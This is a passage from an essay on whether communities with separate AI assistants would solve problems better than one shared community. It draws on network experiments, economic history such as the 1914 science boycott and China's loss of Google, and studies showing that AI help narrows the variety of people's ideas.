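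Connection can also help with one part of a problem and hinder another. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave complex problems to 16-person networks and varied how clustered the networks were, meaning how often a person's contacts were also in contact with each other. People in tightly clustered networks found a wider range of facts but proposed a narrower range of theories. A close-knit community might likewise be good at gathering evidence but poor at thinking of different ways to explain it.

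### Discovery and spread can pull apart

If some separation is useful, it helps to know which pattern of connections works best. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* (Cantor, Chimento et al., 2021) compared six patterns in a simulated version of the remedy game, with populations of 64, 144 and 324. Everyone in a given population had the same number of contacts, and only the arrangement differed. The simplest arrangement linked people at random, and the most structured was a multilevel society, in which small groups belong to larger clusters, much as hunter-gatherer bands do.

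In one version of the simulation, a discovery immediately reached all of the discoverer's contacts, and fully connected populations were an estimated 65 percent slower to join the two paths than randomly linked ones. When people instead passed on what they knew to one contact at a time, the difference shrank to 3 percent. Word of mouth is slow enough that people in different parts of a population can stay on different paths for a while, even if everyone is free to talk to everyone.

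A shared AI assistant could make ideas spread more as they do in the first version. A teacher who hears of a new method from a colleague learns it through one contact, but if an update leads an assistant to recommend that method to every teacher who asks, it reaches all of them at about the same time. The case for some separation is therefore stronger with shared assistants than it was when ideas spread through conversation, as long as people follow the assistants' recommendations.

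No pattern of contacts was best in every case. When discoveries spread to all contacts at once, the multilevel society was the slowest to join the paths in seven of the 11 combinations of population size and number of contacts. When people told one contact at a time, the multilevel society was usually the fastest, at least where people had many contacts. But in large populations, the divisions that helped someone make the final discovery then slowed its spread, so multilevel societies and other populations made up of distinct groups took the longest to get it to a majority.

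Luck mattered more than the pattern of connections. For a given population and number of contacts, no pattern differed from the random one by more than about 15 percent, while repeated runs on the same network differed far more, depending largely on whether the first few discoveries lay on one path or on both. Population size also had a larger effect than the pattern, with bigger populations joining the paths in about 40 percent less time. These results give little support for trying to design an ideal network of communities, but they do suggest avoiding the extreme in which everyone hears of everything at once.

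Moser and Smaldino used their own simulation of the game to test whether a population does better with many small groups or a few large ones. They arranged tight-knit groups in a circle, each joined to the next by a single link. At any given population size, many small groups joined the paths sooner. But nobody in their simulation forgets, so being small did not put a group at a disadvantage. In the tree model, where people make copying errors, sixty groups of ten did badly.

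Their main finding is that every change that made discovery faster, except larger numbers in some comparisons, also widened the gap between people with the best and worst remedies at the moment when someone joined the paths. The gap closed later as the discovery spread, but that can take a long time in a slow network, and if the discovery were a medical treatment, the people left behind would be patients.

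Variety could also be kept in this simulation without separate groups. When Moser and Smaldino left everyone connected but gave each contact only some chance of hearing about a discovery, people also joined the paths sooner. The gap between best and worst stayed smaller than with separate groups, because news spread slowly to every part of the population instead of stopping at the edge of a group.

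### Transient diversity

A group can also settle too early when the problem has no landscape, only two options and unreliable evidence about them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated communities of scientists who choose between two methods without knowing which is better. Each scientist uses the method that looks better so far and shares the results with contacts. A run of bad luck can make a whole community abandon the better method for good, because nobody learns anything more about a method once everyone stops using it. Zollman found that communities in which scientists hear from only a few others end up with the better method more often, but more slowly, than communities in which everyone hears from everyone.

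In a simple example, three clinics each try a new treatment on ten patients. The new treatment works for 60 percent of patients and the old one for 50 percent, but the doctors know only the old treatment's rate. They will drop the new treatment if it helps fewer than half of the patients whose results they know.

If the clinics pool their results, they have 30 patients, and there is about a 10 percent chance that bad luck makes all three drop the treatment. If they keep their results separate, each clinic has a 17 percent chance of dropping it, but the chance that all three do is only 0.5 percent. At least one clinic will probably still be using it and can later show the others that it works.

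Separation has a drawback here too, because there is a 42 percent chance that at least one clinic wrongly drops the treatment and gives its patients something worse in the meantime. The benefit of separation also depends on the evidence being limited. With 100 patients per clinic, the chance that the pooled results mislead everyone falls below one in a thousand, so the clinics can share from the start with little risk.

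Separated communities have what Zollman called transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for people to find the better ones and then gives way to agreement. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that this diversity explains why many apparently unrelated things help groups solve problems. Examples include sparse networks, stubborn people who continue with an approach after others have dropped it, and noisy communication, which keeps people from copying exactly. In the tree model, a small rate of copying errors sometimes led to more complex ideas in a single undivided group, because people who failed to learn one idea went off in a new direction.

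All of these mechanisms either widen the search or delay agreement, and according to Smaldino and colleagues, all of them lead to better solutions but take longer. A society that needs a vaccine this year can therefore tolerate less delay than one that is working out how to teach fractions.

### When partial separation helps

Many of the questions people ask an AI assistant, such as how to fill in a tax form, have a correct answer, so a community gains nothing by exploring alternatives as it would in the remedy game. These questions fit the tree model with r at 1, in which any division only makes people learn more slowly and forget faster. Separation is more useful for problems with many interacting parts, such as how to run a school or organise care for old people, and for those where progress comes from combining separate traditions.

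Even then, separate groups help only if they do different things. In three of the twelve groups in Montpellier, all the pairs took the same path, as we would expect if each pair had tossed a coin. Players were also somewhat more likely to find A3 than B3, and Derex and Boyd suspect this was because people liked to mix warm-coloured ingredients. If so, a shared taste for certain colours was enough to make people who had never met more likely to take the same path.

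Community-tailored assistants that run on the same base model could share a much stronger bias. If the model steered each pair onto the A path 90 percent of the time, all three pairs would take the same path in 73 percent of groups. The communities would then have the disadvantages of being small without the variety that is supposed to make up for them.

How people sort themselves also matters. Gomez and Lazer (2019, *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*) found in simulations that groups do best in the long run when people with similar knowledge are clustered together and people with different abilities are mixed. Clustering similar knowledge helps because each cluster preserves something the others lack. A professional community, such as nurses or civil engineers, comes fairly close to this arrangement, since its members share a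 body of knowledge but differ in what they are good at. It is less clear that a political community does, since its members may agree about taxes without knowing anything that other people don't.

The amount of contact also differs. The successful groups in Montpellier worked apart for half of the game and then exchanged one visitor at a time, whereas nearly all users of the smaller chatbots also visit the big ones. If these users carry ideas back and forth, communities today are closer to the high-migration runs of the tree model, and too much flow between them would be more likely to limit variety than too little.

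Finally, separation helps only if people eventually learn from other groups. The students in Montpellier saw every remedy's score, so a visitor with a better remedy didn't have to persuade anyone. In Zollman's model, scientists believe the results their contacts report. Outside these studies, people may have no scores to compare, or may distrust the community that a better idea comes from. Each group can then keep the best idea it found on its own, even after contact.

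## Economic evidence on divided and shared knowledge

In the models and games described so far, researchers controlled how much groups could learn from one another. Governments have similarly limited what whole countries could learn from each other, through war, boycott and censorship, and economists have measured what happened to science and invention afterwards. Economists also have several theories about why division should matter. Most imply that a shared pool of ideas is better, but one explains why people who share a pool might neglect things worth knowing.

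### Why a larger pool is worth more

Only one family can eat a loaf of bread, but any number of families can use the recipe. Economists call things like the recipe nonrival. Suppose that ten communities each come up with one useful idea a year. Each person gains one idea a year if the communities are closed and ten if they share, without any extra inventing. Henrich's case for large groups depends on people copying badly, but the argument from nonrivalry would hold even if everyone copied perfectly.

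Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a theory of history on this point. He assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something everyone can use, so technology improves faster when there are more people:

growth rate of technology = g × population

Here g is the inventiveness of the average person. Kremer also assumes, following Malthus, that people had more children whenever better technology let them feed more, so population grew along with technology. A population twice as large should then grow at twice the percentage rate, and Kremer found that world population roughly followed this pattern for most of history.

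Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years. In *More people, more ideas*, Collins quotes his ranking of their technology in 1500. The Old World, the largest region, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars, followed by mainland Australia and then Tasmania. Population density, which reflects technology in Kremer's theory, was also higher in larger regions.

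A handful of regions can't prove much, especially as they also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate. The Old World was also hardly a single community, since it contained hundreds of states, languages and religions, linked by trade, conquest and migration. At most, the ranking supports exchange between communities, and it gives no reason to want fewer of them.

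Sharing matters even more if people make new ideas by combining old ones, as players did in the Montpellier remedy game. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a theory of growth based on such combinations in 1998, comparing inventors to plant breeders who cross existing varieties. The number of possible crosses rises much faster than the number of varieties. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of the pairs are useful, people gain 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 pairs that nobody has tried, which yield another 61 ideas.

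Here is what happens to the same 100 ideas if we divide them equally among closed pools:

| Closed pools | Ideas in each | Possible pairs, all pools together | Possible triples, all pools together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 2 | 50 | 2,450 | 39,200 |
| 5 | 20 | 950 | 5,700 |
| 10 | 10 | 450 | 1,200 |

Splitting ideas among ten closed pools rules out 91 percent of the possible pairs and more than 99 percent of the possible triples. After two rounds of combining pairs, a single pool has 210 ideas, while the ten closed pools have about 105 in total.

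The counts in the table are for pools with no ideas in common. If all ten pools started with the same ten ideas, sharing ideas between them would add no new pairs.

The table also assumes that people can try every pair, which is rarely true. Thomas Edison's laboratory tested thousands of plant fibres before choosing bamboo for its light bulbs. If a society could test only 400 pairs a year, both the single pool and the ten closed pools would contain enough pairs for the first year, and division would not reduce the number tested until the closed pools ran out. Weitzman thought that growth was ultimately limited by people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, rather than by a shortage of potential ideas. AI systems that test combinations cheaply would loosen this limit, and closed pools would then run out sooner.

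### Why markets may neglect what pays off later

"Diversity and Technological Progress", by the economist Daron Acemoglu, gives a reason to worry about a shared pool. He argues that companies will do too little work on alternatives to the technology in use, because by the time an alternative has a market, somebody else will have improved on their work. Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, illustrates this with electric cars, which few people were buying at the time. A company that invented a better one would have made little money immediately, and would probably have had to compete with something better still once the market grew. But its invention could have been a valuable step towards the later ones.

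Kortum reduces the argument to a small model. Researchers work either on the current technology or on an alternative that nobody uses yet. Four numbers determine how they divide their time:

- λ is how many improvements a year they would make if they all worked on the current technology.
- φ is the chance, per year, that the alternative replaces the current technology.
- ζ is how much easier it is to improve the alternative, which has more unexplored possibilities.
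- r is the interest rate, which makes later profits worth less.

Researchers go wherever they expect to earn more, and they stop switching when both kinds of work pay equally well. At that point:

share of research on the alternative = [(ζ − 1)φ − r] / (ζλ)

If λ is 0.5 (one improvement every two years), φ is 10 percent, improving the alternative is twice as easy, and the interest rate is 4 percent, the market puts 6 percent of research into the alternative. A planner who cared about everyone's benefit would put all of it there. They differ because an inventor stops earning when a rival makes the next improvement, but society keeps the benefit of the earlier one, which the rival built on. In Acemoglu's own model, the planner spreads research more evenly, but the market neglects the alternative in both models.

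Acemoglu suggests that diversity among researchers can partly make up for this. People with different interests, skills or beliefs may work on something unprofitable because they think it matters. This is probably the best economic argument for community-tailored assistants, since a religious order or a ministry of culture may pay for work that no company would. Longbeard's scans of unread books in Rome might be an example.

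Kortum doubts that competition holds alternatives back. He suggests that electric cars were poor because their batteries were poor, and that improving batteries takes a large group of talented people who learn from one another. More researchers would attract still more, up to a point. He calls this speculative, but later events fit it fairly well. Electric cars improved greatly, partly because laptop and phone makers had been paying for better batteries for years. Battery research had a critical mass of people because one industry could use what another had learned.

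If Kortum is right, a community that takes up a neglected approach alone may be too small to make progress, and if Acemoglu is right, its work is valuable mainly because other people will eventually build on it. Both arguments support having communities work on different things and stay in contact.

### The break in science after 1914

Before the First World War, scientists read one another's journals and met at international congresses with little regard for borders. The war split them into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists prolonged the split with a boycott that lasted until 1926.

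Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used this break to measure what scientists lose when they cannot follow the best work elsewhere. They first measured how far exchange had fallen. Stamps in Harvard's library show that the delay between a German chemistry journal's publication and its arrival rose from about 26 days before the war to about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Germany sent no delegates to the mathematicians' congresses of 1920 and 1924 because it was not invited.

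After 1914, the share of citations that went to recent work from the enemy camp also fell, by about 85 percent relative to citations of work from scientists' own countries. Scientists kept citing the enemy's older papers, which suggests that they were unaware of the newer ones rather than unwilling to credit their enemies.

The economists then compared scientists who had depended on foreign research with scientists who had not. Before the war, 32 percent of the top research that American biochemists cited came from the Central camp, mostly Germany, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, but the biochemists should have suffered more if losing foreign research did harm. The estimates imply that the biochemists' output in leading journals fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. For Italian physicists, among the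 most dependent on enemy research, the estimated fall was 55 percent relative to a field that had relied only on top research from home.

Scientists who had depended on research from the enemy camp also produced less work that led to Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Their output had still not caught up by 1930.

Iaria and colleagues also tested whether the war had harmed these scientists in other ways. The result holds when they leave out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, and when they account for how many people each country lost. Obituaries show that scientists who depended on foreign research were no more likely to die than others. Citations by scientists in neutral countries to work from non-neutral countries did not fall either, as they might have if the war had disrupted science equally everywhere.

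Scientists who had depended on the very best research lost the most output. Those who relied on the top 1 percent lost about twice as much as those who relied on the top 3 percent. More productive scientists also lost far more papers than less productive ones. This gives some support to people who want separate communities, because it suggests that sharing only the best ideas could bring much of the benefit of sharing widely.

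The camps developed in different directions during the break. The titles of their papers became less similar, by about half a standard deviation on the economists' measure. In the tree model in the previous section, this kind of divergence supplies the variety that later combinations need, which raises the question of whether it helped once the camps were talking again.

The study can't show whether divergence between the camps also brought gains, because it compares scientists who lost more access with scientists who lost less, and a benefit that reached both groups equally would not show up. The strictest version of the analysis also removes anything that made a whole field in one camp more productive in a given year, such as the rise of quantum mechanics in the 1920s. The study does measure well the harm to people whom the break cut off from work they needed, and any gain from divergence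 would have to be large to make up for it.

### When a country loses a search engine

In 1914, the obstacle was getting hold of a journal. Iaria and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle today is finding the best work among millions of papers. China's loss of Google gives an idea of how much search matters, because most of the papers and websites people had found through Google were still online afterwards.

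Google stopped censoring its Chinese search page in 2010 after a cyber-attack, and in the dispute that followed, its search engine became very hard to use from mainland China. In June 2014 users there lost access to its remaining services too. Researchers have studied both events:

| Study | Event | Who it compares | Estimated effect in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussinger and Palladini | 2010 exit | Economists in China with those in Taiwan and Hong Kong | Publications down 28%, citations down 30% |
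| Zheng and Wang | 2014 block | Patents from China with similar patents from five nearby places | Value of inventions down about 8%, or $57,000 |

Each of these figures is a difference in differences, which is the change in the Chinese results after the event minus the change in the comparison group over the same period.

Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation*, studied economists because they need little equipment and publish almost entirely in journals. If losing access to information reduced their output, economists with other sources should have been less affected when Google left China. Economists with foreign co-authors were indeed less affected, publishing about 20 percent less. The decline was again largest, at 39.5 percent, for the quarter of economists with the most citations per paper.

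Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the great firewall*, compared inventors in China with inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore who had filed similar American patents. After China blocked Google, the patents of inventors in China combined knowledge from less distant fields. The change was smaller for inventors with many collaborators and larger in technologies close to science. *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* reports that after Google's exit, Chinese firms that relied on foreign knowledge produced fewer and worse inventions and cited fewer foreign patents.

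The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. China's universities and patent system were changing quickly for other reasons, and outcomes in Taiwan or Japan may differ from what would have happened in China with Google. If most of the harm came in 2010, the 2014 study's 8 percent figure would understate the total, because its inventors had already been affected before the study's starting point. But three studies of different people all found a decline, and in the two that made the comparison, the decline was smaller for people who had other ways to learn from abroad.

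This case is closer to AI assistants than the war is. Baidu, China's remaining search engine, ranked Chinese-language results above foreign ones. Researchers who knew exactly what they wanted could still find it, but they were less likely to come across something unfamiliar. A community's assistant that searches approved sources first could have the same effect on people who use no other assistant, even if it blocks nothing.

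Ideas can flow quickly again when a barrier falls. Ran Abramitzky and Isabelle Sin studied 800,000 book translations from before and after the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. After the collapse, translations from Western languages into the languages of formerly communist countries quadrupled and soon approached Western levels. Translations among the communist countries' own languages fell by two thirds, which suggests that much of the earlier exchange had depended on the political bloc rather than on what readers wanted. A translation shows only that an idea arrived, and the study doesn't measure whether these translations led to more discoveries.

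The war, the loss of Google and the end of communism all changed how much people could learn from others. These events don't show whether many communities that share ideas freely do better than a single community. Scholars usually turn to the history of Europe to answer that question.

### Europe's many states and its one republic of letters

After Rome fell, no ruler controlled most of Europe for long, while China was a single empire for much of that time. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that Europe's political division helped it produce modern science, but only because its scholars formed a single community across borders, which they called the Republic of Letters. Its members exchanged books and letters, often in Latin, and judged one another's work.

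Galileo's case shows how political division and a shared scholarly community worked together. After his trial in 1633, the Inquisition forbade the publication of his books. He wrote *Two New Sciences* under house arrest near Florence, and a printer in Leiden, in the Protestant Dutch Republic, published it in 1638. Europe had many governments, so no authority could ban the book everywhere. Scholars across the continent could read it because they shared languages and networks of booksellers.

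In Mokyr's account, division without the Republic of Letters would not have been enough. A scholar who could reach readers only in Tuscany would have had a small audience and few possible patrons. Most of the work of writing a great book is the same for ten readers as for ten thousand, so larger audiences make more such books worth writing.

David de la Croix, Frédéric Docquier, Alice Fabre and Robert Stelter tested part of this account using records of thousands of scholars who taught at European universities between 1000 and 1800. They estimated each scholar's ability and each university's quality, and found that better scholars moved further and were more strongly drawn to better universities. They attribute this to political division, which gave scholars other places to work, and to Latin, which let them teach there.

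This is good evidence that scholars could take their ideas elsewhere. It doesn't show that Europe made more discoveries than it would have made under one government, because there is no united Europe to compare it with.

India was also divided among rival states in the eighteenth century, as it had been for much of its history, but it did not have a scientific revolution like Europe's. Mokyr could answer this objection by arguing that India lacked an equivalent of the Republic of Letters. That may be right, but it leaves Europe as the main example of political division combined with a shared scholarly community, and Europe was unusual in many other ways.

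Division also did great harm. The Thirty Years' War killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people in the German lands, and rivalry among European states eventually led to the First World War. States independent enough to protect a dissenter can also delay the exchange of ideas or cut it off altogether. Borders between states saved Galileo's book, but they later delayed chemistry journals by a year and a half.

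If Mokyr is right, the discovery of good ideas depends on how many authorities can separately decide to allow an idea. A society with one AI company has one such authority, and offering ten tailored assistants on that company's model may not add many more, since the company could change how the model treats a subject for all ten. Ten companies with their own models would protect new ideas better, even if each company had customers from every community.

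### The cost of building the same model many times

Communities that work independently in this way pay for some things more than once. Economists call a cost fixed if it stays the same however many people use the product. If ten communities each develop the same product, they pay its fixed cost ten times instead of once.

For AI, the fixed cost depends enormously on which layer of the assistant a community wants to own. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that training Grok 4, then one of the leading models, had cost about $490 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in the same year that it spent $294,000 on computing to turn an existing base model, V3, into a reasoning model, R1. That is less than a thousandth as much. Dividing these costs among users gives:

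| Users who share the cost | Training a model like Grok 4 | Adapting a model, at R1's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $0.49 each | Less than $0.01 each |
| 1 million | $490 each | $0.29 each |
| 100,000 | $4,900 each | $2.94 each |
| 10,000 | $49,000 each | $29.40 each |

These figures are rough. DeepSeek's figure leaves out salaries and earlier research, and it comes from a company with unusually skilled engineers. A community that only needed a system prompt and a library of its own documents could pay much less. A leading model from 2025 is no longer close to leading, so a community that wanted to keep up would have to pay repeatedly, probably at higher prices.

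DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3 itself at about $6 million, which would be $6 each for a million people. So a medium-sized community could afford its own base model if it accepted one well behind the best. Switzerland has made roughly this choice with Apertus, which others can build on without repeating all of the work.

Duplicated work can be useful. Several companies now pay to train leading models, and if they try different methods, one may find something that the others missed. In Acemoglu's model, markets undersupply work on alternative methods. Ten teams that use the same method on the same data add much less, although they still protect users against a single company's decisions.

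Most communities can have their own assistant for a few dollars a member or less, as long as it runs on a model that someone else has trained. Fixed costs therefore encourage many assistants and few base models. Whether these assistants would give communities different ideas to exchange depends on how strongly a shared base model pulls its users towards the same ideas.

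## How similar shared AI assistants make people's ideas

The case for splitting AI assistants among communities depends on how much a shared assistant reduces the variety of its users' ideas. If people could share one assistant and still have as many different ideas as before, there would be little reason to divide them among many. Most experiments have found some reduction, but its size depends on how researchers measure variety and on what people ask the assistant to do.

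### How researchers score variety

Most studies turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. The program that does this has learned from large amounts of text to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If a and b are the lists for two texts, then:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between the arrows that represent them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers score a group by averaging the similarity over all pairs of its texts, or by comparing each text with the average of the others. A higher score means the group's texts are less varied.

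Similarity scores from embeddings depend on wording as well as meaning. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give examples from lists of ideas for keeping fit. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit, worded differently, scored only 0.37. An AI model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. AI models write in a more uniform style than people do, so embeddings make the models' ideas look more alike than they are. When Deng and colleagues sorted ideas into categories instead, the gap in variety between people and an AI model was only a third to a half as large.

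A similarity score of 0.7 is not evidence that two people, or two models, had the same idea. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that AI answers to unrelated questions typically score about 0.11, while answers to the same question score about 0.7 even when they give different ideas. For example, "time is a river" and "time is a thief" are different ideas, but they share a subject and a form.

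None of these scores measures quality. Random sentences would score as highly varied, so a study also needs people to judge whether the ideas are good.

### When people take ideas from the same assistant

In the best-known experiment, published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some could request one plot idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, some could request up to five, and the rest had no help. Readers found the stories by people with AI ideas more creative, but these stories were also more alike. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) reports that average similarity, on a scale of 100, was 90.0 for writers without help, 90.8 for those who could get one idea, and 90.7 for those who could get five. These differences are statistically significant but small.

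Later studies often found that AI narrowed people's ideas more. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reviewed 28 studies with 8,214 participants and estimated that AI help reduces the variety of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea was unique without AI, but with ChatGPT, 94 percent of the ideas overlapped with someone else's, and nine people separately named their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

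A more recent experiment shows which kind of help causes the narrowing. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, recruited 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers. Each wrote metaphors for four bad experiences, such as a boring class or a messy room, and explained why each metaphor fitted. One group worked alone. A second group saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing. The third group had to think of their own metaphors, and GPT-4o then suggested explanations. The table gives the average similarity of the metaphors in each group:

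| Help from AI | Native English speakers | Other writers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Suggested explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Writers who saw the same model's metaphors produced a clearly narrower set, and most of the extra variety that non-native speakers had brought disappeared. Writers who had to think of their own metaphors kept nearly all of their variety. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, this second set of writers' texts also became more alike, so the AI had made their prose more uniform with little effect on their ideas. A teacher who asks an assistant how to teach fractions is in a similar position to the writers who saw the model's metaphors. A teacher who asks it to write up a method they have already tried is closer to the writers who thought of their own.

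The metaphors became more alike, but their ratings improved. A separate panel of 351 people rated them without knowing who had used AI. Among writers who saw AI metaphors, native speakers gained about 5 points on a 100-point scale for novelty and surprise, and 3 for how well the metaphor and its explanation worked. The others gained about 4 points for how well the metaphor and explanation worked, with no clear gain in novelty and surprise. Novelty and surprise improved most among the weakest metaphors. Individual writers therefore have good reason to use the AI's suggestions, even though the group ends up with less variety.

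People may not notice AI making their ideas more similar, because a single list of its ideas can look varied. Deng and colleagues compared 99 people with 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o, each of which produced ten ideas for fitness products. Within a single list, the model moved into new categories as fast as a person did. But across all the lists, the people covered 208 combinations of purpose, customer need and type of product, while the model covered 89. People draw on different experiences, so a birdwatcher might think of an app that plans walks around migrating birds, whereas every session starts from the same model.

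AI models' ideas may be getting less varied. Deng and colleagues found about 14 of their 28 categories among the first ideas from ten people. Ten sessions of GPT-4o covered about nine, and ten sessions of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol covered about four. Model-written ideas were also less varied than people's in all five datasets that *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared, although the difference ranged from small to very large.

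Most of this evidence comes from short creative tasks. For evidence from real work, Deng and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million research papers, which found that AI tools made individual scientists more productive while scientists as a group explored a narrower range of topics. This is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment, because scientists who use AI may differ from other scientists in many ways, but it concerns people trying to make discoveries.

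### Whether rival companies' models bring variety

People could avoid some of this narrowing by using different companies' assistants, if those assistants suggested different things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended questions, collecting 50 answers per question from each. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, China's DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may therefore supply much less variety than their number suggests.

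The bottom of that range is barely above the score Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas, so some pairs of models may be more different than they look. But the effect remained in their re-analysis, where answers from the same model still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas. They also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the answers included a river.

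People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so a crowd of human writers might also have made the comparison often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this by collecting answers from people online, but suspected that AI had written most of them. Dong and Yakura had a better comparison, because they stopped sessions in which writers repeatedly left the page. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba facts about each writer, such as age, education and first language, and told the models to answer as that writer. Each model's metaphors were less varied than those of any human group, including the people who had seen AI suggestions.

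On questions with a correct answer, two good models will often agree because both are right, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models got wrong. In one set of 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so models that picked among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. They agreed 60 percent of the time. In another set, of 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to agree on a wrong answer, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

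When evaluators share judgments, someone who needs only one acceptance is more likely to be rejected by all of them. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, but a good applicant with an unusual CV would also have had fewer than 20 independent chances. The same could happen to an unusual idea if every community's assistant rated it poorly.

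Yet rival models differ in a useful way, since one can be right where others are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that on about 5 percent of a set of mathematics problems, every model in the group tested was wrong. For each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right.

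In a society with many models, at least one would therefore nearly always give the correct answer, but often only a minority would. People could find that answer by testing what the models say, but would miss it if they followed the majority. Having several vendors is most useful where feedback is strong, as in engineering, and least useful where people can judge an answer only by how many assistants agree on it.

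### Why fitting a culture may not add variety

Cultural communities have an added reason to worry about shared assistants, because the assistants narrow people's ideas towards the views of particular groups. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* summarises a review by psychologists and computer scientists, which concluded that AI systems tend to reflect the views of people who are Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male. Building assistants that match other cultures better does not guarantee that the assistants will differ much from one another.

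Suppose a survey asks people how important tradition is, from 1 to 10. The typical answer is 3 in one community and 7 in another. Two pairs of assistants could fit these communities equally well:

| | First community | Second community | Error in each | Difference between communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 7 | | 4 |
| Cautious assistants | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Exaggerating assistants | 1 | 9 | 2 | 8 |

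The cautious assistants remove the disagreement entirely, and the exaggerating ones double it. A developer who measured only how well each assistant fits its own community would see no difference between the pairs.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, tested 18 base models for this problem, using 19 cultures and 223 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. In the main test, they told each model to answer as a person from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand in turn. They scored how closely the answers matched each country's most common answers and how much the five sets differed from each other. On a 100-point scale, the countries' real answers differed by 44 points, while the models' answers differed by 20 to 36.

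Across the 18 models, how well a model fitted the five cultures had almost no correlation with how varied its answers were (−0.12). Grok 3, for instance, fitted the cultures well but gave them similar answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most varied answers but fitted less well. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.56 to 0.37, so the study does not rule out a moderate link. A model that fitted perfectly would reproduce all the human variety, but these models were far enough from perfect that a better fit did not indicate more variety. A better score on Longbeard's fidelity test, for example, would not show that Catholics were getting ideas that others lacked.

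Xu and colleagues also calculated how much variety would result if each culture could use a different base model, trying all 1.89 million ways of assigning the 18 models to the five cultures. The most varied combination beat the most varied single model by only 1.65 points and was still about six points below the human figure. When the five simulated people saw one another's answers and responded again, their differences shrank by 1.27 points on average, and more rounds did not restore them.

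These assistants were tailored only with an instruction that named a culture. Fine-tuning or a library of 32,000 church documents might have a larger effect. The survey also covers values, so it cannot show whether an assistant would suggest different ways to run a school. Still, an instruction is the cheapest form of tailoring and the one small communities are most likely to use.

### Four centuries of Go openings

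Experiments last minutes, but records of the board game Go cover centuries. Players take turns placing stones on a grid to try to surround territory, and they have long argued about the best way to open. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games between high-level human players from 1600 to 2024.

Beheim measured variety with a formula that gives the effective number of openings:

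effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of games that begin with opening i. If players use four openings equally often, the effective number is 4. If one of the four accounts for 97 percent of games and the others for 1 percent each, the number falls to about 1.2. Players in the database used 256 openings, but eight accounted for 90 percent of games, so the effective number is only about 11.

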